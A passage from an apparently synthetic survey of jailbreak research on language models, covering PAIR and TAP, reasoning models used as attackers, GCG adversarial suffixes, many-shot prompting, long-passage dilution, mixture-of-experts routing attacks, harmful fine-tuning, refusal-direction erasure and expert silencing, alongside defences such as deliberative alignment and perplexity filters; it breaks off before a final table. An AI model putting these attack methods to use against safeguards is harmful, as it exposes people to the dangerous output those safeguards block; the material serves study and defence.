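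Giarrusso and colleagues measured how these approaches compare when ordinary people try them. They gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, mostly in Italian. The nine tasks included eliciting bias, obtaining harmful information and extracting a hidden word. The researchers labelled all 1,364 conversations by hand, using seven families of technique. Of the attacks, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

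| Family | Conversations | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning: false premises, gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload: distracting or complicated tasks | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict: instructions that compete with refusal | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation: claimed authority | 100 | 11.0% |
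| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

The data-poisoning family also includes long contexts filled with examples of compliance. A separate group of 51 conversations used strings that earlier researchers had found by computer search, and the attacks succeeded in 23.5% of those conversations.

The ranking is less reliable than it looks because most conversations combined several techniques and count in more than one row, the students chose which technique to use on which task, and most gaps between neighbouring rows are small enough to be chance. The clearest result is that plain requests did worst. Escalation also did well on its own, succeeding in 12 of the 36 conversations that used no other technique. DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations two years after they had become famous, which reflects the small model's weak safety training more than the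 strength of the prompts.

Giarrusso and colleagues also gave GPT-5, a much stronger model, the users' messages from 91 of the successful attacks and asked whether each conversation was a jailbreak attempt. It recognised 66% of them, and 78% when given the list of families.

### A second model does the rewriting

Finding a frame that works takes people time, but software can automate the search. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacking model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model uses the answer and score to revise the prompt, and the loop repeats until the judge reports success or the limit on attempts is reached. Unlike random respelling, this method uses refusals to guide the next attempt. In the guessing game, for example, if the target refuses to name the word in a story, the attacking model might try a crossword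 next.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) adds branching, so the attacker writes several revisions at each step, drops the unpromising ones and continues from the rest. Both methods need only black-box access.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes three sets of instructions for PAIR's attacker, based on role play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. PAIR therefore automates techniques that people were already using. It found jailbreaks for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro within a handful of queries and without specialised hardware, but had less success against Llama 2 and the first two generations of Claude. It still works well on newer open models. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), PAIR succeeded on 44% to 69% of requests against six undefended reasoning models,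 which write out a chain of thought before they answer. When the defence was to paraphrase prompts with synonyms, PAIR still succeeded on 38% to 49%. Filtering out improbable text made no consistent difference, as expected for an attack written in fluent prose.

### Reasoning models as attackers

In PAIR, the target sees each prompt without the earlier attempts. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, instead let the attacker hold a conversation. Four reasoning models each received a harmful goal and advice on strategy in their system prompt, then talked to each of nine target models for ten turns, starting with a neutral greeting. Across 70 goals, the attackers sent the targets 25,200 messages. Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as success.

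At least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded on 68 of the 70 goals, which gives the headline result of 97.14%. The chance that a given conversation works is much lower. Even in cybercrime, the category with the most successes, under 8% of the targets' answers got the top score.

The breakdown by model is more useful. Each figure below is again the share of goals on which the model succeeded, or failed to resist, at least once.

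| Attacker | Goals achieved against any target | Target | Goals lost to any attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | o4-mini | 34% |
| | | Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| | | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The attackers flattered the target or built rapport in 85% of their messages, and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%. Qwen3 did badly because it kept explaining its tactics to the target and sometimes confused its own role with the target's. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini usually stopped once the target had complied, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

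Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they put the requests to the targets directly and almost never got a top-scoring answer. In the second, the attacker on a subset of goals was DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, and only 4 of 900 answers got the top score. They conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack. The evidence is thin because it comes from one non-reasoning attacker, and Qwen3's failure shows that reasoning alone isn't enough. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models through reinforcement learning. Calling Hagendorff's attackers "autonomous" also needs qualification, because they apparently failed when they were given only a brief order to jailbreak, without the advice.

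Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of models gets better at breaking other models' safeguards. The attackers could break models of their own generation, but they succeeded on only 2 of 70 goals against Claude 4 Sonnet, which also belonged to that generation. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the developer trained the target. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

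A simple countermeasure worked well in a small test. The researchers attached a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had sought harm or escalated towards it. With the reminder, only 5 of 900 messages to DeepSeek-R1, covering ten goals, led to a top-scoring answer. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt.

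### Teaching a model to reason about policy

A model can also be trained to apply safety rules without a reminder. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its written safety policy in the system prompt and has a model reason through difficult requests using it. It removes the policy from the resulting examples before training on them, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules unprompted. It then uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the policy. Earlier methods used written rules only to label good and bad answers, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels.

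In OpenAI's published example, o1 decodes a ROT13 request, flags the attempt to trick it, checks the policy and refuses. The same reasoning can apply to a persona or an appeal for sympathy, because the policy concerns what the user would get. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests.

Cao and colleagues built a variant in which the model drafts a short summary of the answer it would give, compares that summary with the policy, and only then answers or refuses. A story can hide what a user wants, but it is usually clear from the summary. They trained Llama 3.1-8B on about 80,000 examples, and used reinforcement learning in a second version. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated unsafe.

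| Attack | Original model | Trained on examples | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 74% | 30% | 3% |
| TAP | 58% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Persuasion | 35% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Nested fiction | 48% | 0.6% | 0% |

The same judge supplied the reward in the reinforcement learning, which could make the results in the last column look better than they should, but two other judges also rated nearly all of those answers safe. They disagreed more about the original model, where one of them put PAIR's success rate at 42% instead of 74%.

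A defence that holds up against a fixed list of prompts may be much weaker against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises prompts in response to refusals. When Cao and colleagues reused PAIR prompts developed against GPT-4o mini, the model trained on examples gave unsafe answers to 10% of them. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the trained model directly, the figure was 30%.

The drawbacks were modest. On a mathematics test, the extra steps made a similarly trained Qwen model take a third longer. The Llama model's average on three tests of general ability fell from 62% to 58% after reinforcement learning, though the model refused fewer harmless requests than before. The draft can contain harmful material, so a provider may have to hide it from the user.

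It is less clear that reasoning itself protects models. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared training with and without reasoning, and reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance of safety and refusals under PAIR. But the 2026 work on six reasoning models trained them to make the safety decision before the chain of thought begins, and PAIR's success rate fell to between 0% and 4%. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that they could often predict whether four open-weight models would refuse from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The paper also tested existing defences, which mostly made models refuse more harmful and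 harmless requests alike.

Ri and colleagues did not test those models against an attacker that revises its prompts, so their result doesn't contradict the low success rates under PAIR. I think the most likely explanation is that training on policy changes how the model processes a request from the start, and that much of the visible reasoning comes after the decision.

Models trained to reason about safety also still give some unsafe answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained smaller models on stronger models' examples of safety reasoning. When they sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. Unsafe answers were also closer than safe ones to the original model's internal representations. Choosing the answer furthest from the original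 cut attack success by 28% on a collection of DAN-style prompts, but it required generating eight answers and somewhat reduced accuracy on general tests.

A model's reasoning can help an attacker. Fortune (2025) reported on an attack that hides harmful instructions among a model's reasoning steps and succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after training on harmless reasoning problems, reason their way into complying with harmful requests. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning brought attack success back down, although the models still sometimes began to reason their way out of refusing.

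Competing objectives reappear when developers train this defence, because an update that improves safety can make a model worse at mathematics or code. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, call the loss a "safety tax" and try to remove it at each training step. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety objective and g_r that of the reasoning objective. If their inner product is negative, the two updates pull against each other, and the method replaces g_s with

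g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

This subtracts exactly the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning, so a small enough step no longer harms reasoning. It also weakens the safety update. To limit this, Sun and colleagues pick the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

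## Text that exploits the model's architecture

Some jailbreaks work because of specific features of the model's architecture. They use text that would persuade nobody, such as a string of gibberish or hundreds of invented exchanges, unlike jailbreaks that rely on flattery, a cover story or slow escalation, which could work on a person.

### Suffixes found by computer search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the request intact and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens. A computer search looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to open its answer by agreeing and restating the request. It minimises

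loss(s) = −log P(agreeable opening | request, s)

where s is the suffix. The search targets only the opening because a compliant answer tends to continue once it has begun. A search for one complete answer would ignore all the other ways in which the model might comply, and the resulting suffix would fit a single request. Targeting only the first word would be too easy. In the guessing game, the search might find a suffix that withdraws the question and asks for a joke, which also gets a cheerful first word.

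Access to the weights makes this search practical. If a suffix has ten tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are about a million ways to change one token, and a model's refusals reveal little about which change would help. With the weights, software can compute a gradient that estimates the effect of all million changes at once. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The software therefore runs the model on a sample of the promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

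GCG considers replacements at every position in the suffix at each step, whereas an earlier method, AutoPrompt, picked one position and considered replacements only there. Zou and colleagues used each method to optimise one suffix on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tried it on 100 new requests. GCG's suffix worked on 84% of the new requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%, though both methods ran the model equally often.

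These rates probably overstate how much harmful help the model gave. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) adopted Zou and colleagues' scoring, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals. A rambling or useless answer can therefore count as a success.

AI agents can now improve such search methods, mostly by recombining parts of earlier ones, as *Claudini* (2026) showed.

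### When a suffix transfers

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can search for a suffix on an open-weight model and hope that it also works on the target. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two open model families, and then tested them on commercial models using 388 harmful requests.

| Model | Plain request | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
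| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each prompt, which raises its figures relative to the other models'. The fourth suffix was the other three joined. It worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but 24.2% of those to GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the longer text and replied with a request for clarification.

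Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that a search can fit its source models too closely. In one long search, success on other models rose during the first half and then fell, even though the suffix did not get worse on the source models.

Attackers have had much less success in later tests. In *MISROUTER*, Fei, He and colleagues (2026) optimised GCG suffixes on open models and sent them to six hosted services, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat-V3. The suffixes never worked on more than 1.7% of requests. On Mistral-Large, plain requests succeeded 6% to 7% of the time, but requests with a suffix never did. Sam and colleagues' suffixes from Llama-3 8B also hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash.

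The suffixes transferred better to closely related models. Fei and colleagues also tried them on six models fine-tuned from the open models used in the search. GCG's suffixes succeeded on an average of 29% of requests, compared with 8% for requests without a suffix. A business that fine-tunes a public model may therefore be vulnerable to suffixes that an attacker prepared in advance on the public model.

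### Filtering improbable text

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish because nothing in the objective rewards readable text. A filter can use this by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = e^(−(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20 given the tokens before it, the perplexity is 20, and if each probability is 1 in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. The service blocks or examines text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

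Because perplexity is an average, a long message can hide a short suffix. With the same invented numbers, 20 tokens of gibberish after 480 tokens of ordinary text have a combined perplexity of only about 25. To catch such a suffix, a filter has to score short stretches separately. But this makes false alarms more likely, since the scoring model can also assign low probability to program code, chemical formulas and text in rare languages.

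A perplexity filter can't stop fluent attacks such as PAIR. In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey of 43 jailbreak methods, Zhou, Sun and Meng (2026) expect readable prompts to outlast garbled ones for this reason. Attackers with access to a model's weights can also produce readable prompts, as AutoDAN shows. The filter therefore detects the garbled text that GCG's objective produces as a side effect, but doesn't change the model's sensitivity to its input.

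### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Given a few English words with their French translations, for instance, a model will translate the next English word. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability, called in-context learning, to get around safety training. The attacker writes a long, fictitious dialogue in which the assistant keeps answering requests it should refuse, and puts the real request at the end. In the guessing game, the dialogue would be hundreds of rounds in which the assistant gives away the secret word.

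The attack became practical when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In 2023 the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that prompts with five examples never worked on Claude 2.0, while prompts with 256 worked consistently. For requests for harmful help, the success rate had not leveled off even at the longest prompts tested, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

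They also measured the probability the model gave to particular harmful answers, which can reveal a change long before the model produces one. The average followed a power law in the number of examples n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly more examples help, and K sets a limit that no number of examples can overcome. In an invented case of a yes-or-no question with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the probability of the harmful answer is 0.03% after one example, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256.

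*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The formula also explains why ordinary safety training gave limited protection. If K is zero, the number of examples needed to bring the left side down to a level L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised C but didn't reduce α. In the invented case, doubling C would quadruple the number of examples needed, which might be enough to protect a model with a short context window but not one with a long window. They got the same result when they trained models specifically to resist prompts with up to ten examples. They tested these models on at most 30 examples, so the conclusion that hundreds would still jailbreak them is an extrapolation.

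Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws. This suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer who removed the weakness might also damage that useful ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, so the attack needed fewer examples to work on them.

Examples from a variety of other subjects worked about as well as examples on the subject of the final request, but examples from a single other subject failed. An attacker therefore doesn't need to already have the kind of harmful information they want.

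A simple change to the prompt was more effective than training. On one category of requests, a prompt with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Adding a warning before and after the prompt cut the success rate to 2%, while putting examples of refusals in front of it cut the rate only to 54%. Anil and colleagues left open how the warning would affect ordinary long prompts. The basic attack requires an API, the programming interface that developers use, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps don't let users insert an invented conversation history.

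### A harmful request in a harmless document

A long prompt can weaken refusals even if it contains no harmful examples. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) put each harmful request at the start of a long, harmless passage on a related subject. They used 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard test, and a classifier to judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. For comparison, they tried many-shot prompts and a version of PAIR in which each target model served as its own attacker.

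| Model | Plain request | Harmless passage | Many-shot | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% | 15.3% |

The effect is clear on Llama and Qwen. The gain on Gemini is only about five requests, which could be chance, and many-shot prompting worked much better on that model. Mistral refused less often as the passage grew, but it also became worse at carrying out the request, so the attack succeeded slightly less often than asking directly.

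One possible explanation, proposed by Shah and colleagues, is that related text draws attention away from the request. When a layer updates the numbers for a token, it divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it draws on, so a passage that attracts attention leaves less for the request. Their control experiment on Llama counts against their description of length itself as a primary cause of the loss of safety, because random web-page code of the same length had much less effect than a related passage.

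The position of the request also mattered. In a passage of about 20,000 tokens, the attack succeeded less often on Llama the closer the request was to the end. Qwen refused least often when the request was in the middle, but it also produced the fewest harmful answers there, apparently because it overlooked the request. An application that combines a user's question with retrieved documents could put the question last, but this gives no protection when the user writes the whole message.

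Shah and colleagues also argue that a long passage is a better use of an attacker's budget than repeated short attempts. They assume that a budget of B tokens buys

N = B / (P + L)

attempts, where P is the length of the request (about 100 tokens) and L that of the passage. As with repeated respelling, more attempts raise the chance that at least one works. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best passage was 1,000 tokens long, which allows about nine attempts instead of 100 plain ones. With 50,000 tokens, the best length was 10,000, or about five attempts.

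This calculation counts only tokens that the target model processes, not those used to write the passage. Shah and colleagues treat writing it as a one-time task that a small model can handle. But the passage is built around keywords from the request, so an attacker with many different requests would have to write many passages. The formula also ignores the length of the target's answers. Including them would favour the long passage, because a strategy with more attempts produces more answers. The result therefore supports the claim that long passages use the target model efficiently, but doesn't show that they are the most efficient attack overall.

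### Steering a mixture-of-experts model

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of a layer into many sub-networks, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Their results are then combined:

output = Σ pᵢ fᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

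Here x is the list of numbers for the token, fᵢ(x) is the result from expert i, and pᵢ is a weight based on that expert's score. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and four run for each token, each token uses a sixteenth of the experts' parameters. The model can therefore be much larger without needing much more computation per token. Some designs also include shared experts that run for every token.

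Safety training may affect some experts more than others. Earlier attacks bypassed refusals by switching off selected experts, which requires control of the running model. Fei and colleagues designed Misrouter to get a similar effect with text alone. They first recorded which experts in an open model were active when it processed harmful requests, compliant answers to such requests, and ordinary questions. They then used software to search for added text that would shift routing away from experts associated with refusal and towards the others.

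Changing the routing isn't enough, because a different set of experts may still refuse or answer badly. Misrouter therefore adds a stage that also raises the probability of a compliant answer, as GCG does. On one open model, Qwen1.5, optimising only the routing succeeded on 36% of requests, and optimising only the answer succeeded on 76%. Doing both in stages succeeded on 96%, so the routing objective did help when the attacker had the target's weights.

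The evidence from hosted services is weaker. Fei and colleagues optimised text on open models and sent it to the same six services on which GCG had failed, all of which they take to use mixture-of-experts models. They also added it to prompts from FFA, an existing method of rewording requests. These are averages over the six services and two sets of requests:

| Method | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
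| Plain request | 1.5% |
| GCG | 0.3% |
| Misrouter | 3.8% |
| FFA | 35% |
| FFA with Misrouter | 40% |

Fei and colleagues report that the combined attack raised average success from 20.8% to 39.7%. The 20.8% figure is the average for four earlier methods, and it is low partly because GCG failed almost completely. The gain over FFA alone was only about five percentage points, but it was fairly consistent. The combination never did worse than FFA in 12 comparisons, and on GPT-4o mini it raised success on one set of requests from 2% to 18%.

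I doubt that we can credit this gain to routing. The main comparison doesn't include FFA prompts with an ordinary GCG suffix, so any optimised string might have had a similar effect. The researchers also couldn't see which experts ran inside the hosted services.

Two possible defences reduced Misrouter's success rate on Qwen1.5. Extra safety training for the experts least associated with refusal cut it from 96% to 30%, and raising the router's scores for the experts most associated with refusal cut it to 44%. Fei and colleagues call this limited protection. The first defence's reduction of about two thirds seems substantial to me, but 30% is still high. They also expect drawbacks, since the first defence would require retraining many experts and the second would make the model rely on the same few experts for every kind of question.

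### Two ways to sort jailbreaks

In all four attacks, the attacker changes only text when using them, so sorting attacks by what the attacker changes groups a GCG suffix with a poem. Zhou and colleagues instead sort attacks by the weakness they exploit. Two of their four categories concern training. Attacks in the first use text that safety training rarely covered, such as ciphers. Attacks in the second use patterns of human behaviour that the model has absorbed, such as playing a role or yielding to persuasion. The other two categories concern inference, which means running a trained model. Attacks in one use long or distracting prompts to exploit the model's limited attention, and attacks in the other exploit the way an answer depends on its own beginning.

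Sorting attacks by the weakness they exploit helps a developer decide what to fix. Broader safety training could help with unfamiliar kinds of text. If the problem is that a model continues a harmful answer because it has already started it, checks during or after generation are more relevant.

But the categories overlap heavily. In Zhou and colleagues' classification, 30 of the 43 methods exploit weaknesses from both training and inference, and many-shot jailbreaking falls into three of the four categories. They class GCG both as exploiting the start of the answer and as searching through patterns of human behaviour, though the second label fits poorly because GCG produces gibberish. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure how much each weakness contributes to a method's success.

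They also looked for correlations between weaknesses and practical features of the methods. Five methods use white-box access to influence the start of the answer. Their classification gives these counts:

| | Unnatural text | Natural text | Aimed at closed models | Not aimed at closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five white-box methods | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The other 38 methods | 4 | 34 | 33 | 5 |

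For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The counts for text give φ = (4 × 34 − 1 × 4) / √(5 × 38 × 8 × 35), or about 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.88. Those for closed models, whose weights are not public, give −0.53. Both results are statistically significant, but they are based on only five methods, one of which is a faster version of GCG.

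These correlations reflect what researchers have built and which models they chose to attack. They don't measure how well the attacks work, since a method counts the same whether it succeeds on 2% of requests or 90%. The negative correlation with closed models is almost guaranteed, because computing a gradient requires weights that closed services don't provide. It doesn't show whether a finished suffix will transfer to such a service.

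Sorting by what the attacker touches is better for working out who can carry out an attack and where a provider could notice it, provided that preparation is listed separately from use:

| Attack | Touched during use | Needed for preparation | Feature exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | Text | Weights of the target or a similar model | The answer's dependence on its beginning |
| Many-shot | Text, usually laid out as earlier turns | Many examples of compliance | In-context learning |
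| Harmless passage | Text | A model or source for the passage | Probably limited attention |
| Misrouter | Text | Weights of a related mixture-of-experts model | Uneven safety across experts |

A provider can inspect the input for every attack in the table, but the signs to look for differ. A perplexity filter suited to GCG, for example, is unlikely to flag a readable passage. The provider can't stop an attacker from preparing a GCG suffix or a Misrouter prompt, because the attacker does that work on someone else's model.

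## Changing the model's weights or computation

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can jailbreak it by changing the model itself, without clever wording. The computer has to read the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the computer can read and change them too. Safety training leaves most of the model's earlier knowledge in place, so removing the tendency to refuse is usually enough to jailbreak it.

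### Further training

Anyone who can continue a model's training can use examples of compliance to change its weights so that it refuses less often. This takes far less data than the original training because the model can already write useful answers.

An attacker doesn't always need the weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, where a customer uploads training examples and gets access to an adjusted version of a closed model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) shows that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service removed most of its refusals, for less than $0.20. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports a 95% success rate on GPT-4 with 340 examples, and no loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks.

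A provider can inspect the uploaded examples, test the fine-tuned model before releasing it, and keep running its classifiers afterwards. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues got past all three checks with training data in which each example looked harmless on its own. Their fine-tuned GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. OpenAI has long since replaced the models used in these three studies, so the results show that such checks can fail but not how often they fail today.

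Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary, harmless training sets weakened them, though to a lesser extent. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also warns in its post *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning can unintentionally undo safeguards. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records therefore has reason to test the model's refusals again.

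None of this reveals where in a model refusal is located, because training can change any of the weights.

### Erasing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a more targeted method. They averaged a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. The result is a list of numbers, which researchers call a direction because they treat each list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

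Suppose each list had only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction lies entirely along the first number. Erasing it would set the first number to zero for every text and leave the second unchanged, so later layers could no longer use the first number to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The same arithmetic applies in a real model, where the direction is spread over thousands of numbers. An attacker can erase the direction while the model runs or make an equivalent permanent change to the weights.

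Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, erasing a single direction stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction influences refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. However, the edited Llama 2 models still refused many requests when they ran with their default system prompt.

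The edited models did about as well as the originals on most tests of knowledge and mathematics, but worse on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

### More than one direction

Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole families of directions that control refusal. Each family is a cone, made up of every combination

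r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. Any direction in the cone strengthens refusal when added. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as when they lack a capability or the question is too vague to answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, some safety-related and some not. Two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, so they were clearly different.

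Yet adding any of these directions had almost the same effect. On a test set of 200 prompts, as the models refused more harmful requests, they also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, such as whether they cited a policy or asked for missing details. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, and found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and other features specific to one kind.

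Erasing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. When the researchers erased the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, exceeded their capabilities or treated them as people. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals more broadly.

So refusal has a more complicated structure than the 2024 paper's title suggests, but safety refusals do seem to pass through a bottleneck. The bottleneck is a pattern in the activations that many parts of the model may contribute to, so it doesn't have to be located in a few layers or neurons. The extra directions matter more to a defender than to an attacker, because an attacker needs only one that works, and protecting that one could leave others exposed.

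### Switching off experts

An attacker who controls a running mixture-of-experts model can stop the router from choosing the experts that matter for refusal. This is more direct than Misrouter, which steers the router through text.

In *Large Language Lobotomy*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) looked for the relevant experts by pairing 390 harmful requests with harmless ones of nearly the same wording. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the two groups using only the routing, and measured which experts most influenced its predictions. They then silenced more and more of those experts, without changing the weights, until the model complied or its output became incoherent. An automatic judge scored the answers, and people removed those that were only repeated words or characters.

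The attack raised the average success rate on eight open models from 7.3% to 70.4%. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Success before | Success after | Share of experts silenced | Success with as many silenced at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6% | 86.3% | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11.9% | 83.1% | 47.7% | 34.7% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 9.4% | 70.3% | 8.7% | 11.6% |
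| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.9% | 67.2% | 11.4% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 1.3% | 29.4% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Average of all eight | 7.3% | 70.4% | 19.5% | 16.9% |

The random control matters because any damage to a model might make its refusals less reliable. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen experts gave an average success rate of only 16.9%, so the method found experts that matter for refusal.

But the 70.4% comes from many attempts on each request, each silencing a different number of experts. A request that worked at one level of silencing could fail at the next. When the researchers silenced a fixed share of the experts they had identified, the best average was 27.5%. Silencing a larger share lowered it, and two models became incoherent. An attacker who wants one permanently altered model that answers everything would probably do much worse than 70.4%.

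The loss of ability was moderate on average. Scores fell by 5.2 percentage points on ARC, a set of school science questions, by 7.1 on OpenBookQA, another science test, by 3.7 on WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reading, and by 1.1 on a grammar test. They rose by 2.5 on a test of simple inference. Some changes were much larger. GPT-OSS-20B, the model on which the attack worked best, fell from 82.0% to 64.8% on OpenBookQA, while its inference score rose from 56.3% to 75.8%. All five tests have short answers, so they give little evidence of whether a silenced model could still write long, accurate instructions.

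Te Lintelo and colleagues conclude that safety is concentrated in a small set of experts. In some models, a minority of experts does matter far more than the rest, but that minority can number in the hundreds. Counting each layer's experts separately, Qwen3 has 6,144, and 11.4% of them is about 700. In Mixtral, which has 256, the attack had to silence nearly half, and the researchers describe its safety as widely distributed. Phi-3.5 seems to use the same experts for refusing and for writing coherently, which would explain why it became incoherent early in the attack.

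### Stopping before the last layer

Some models can save computation by producing an answer without running all their layers, which researchers call depth-based dynamic inference, or early exit. If refusal depended on the final layers, a model that stopped early would lose some of its safeguards.

Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. They left the original weights alone and added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21, training each exit to imitate the full model's predictions. They then ran the GCG suffix search separately against every exit, using 50 requests from each of two standard sets. The results for Llama 3 were:

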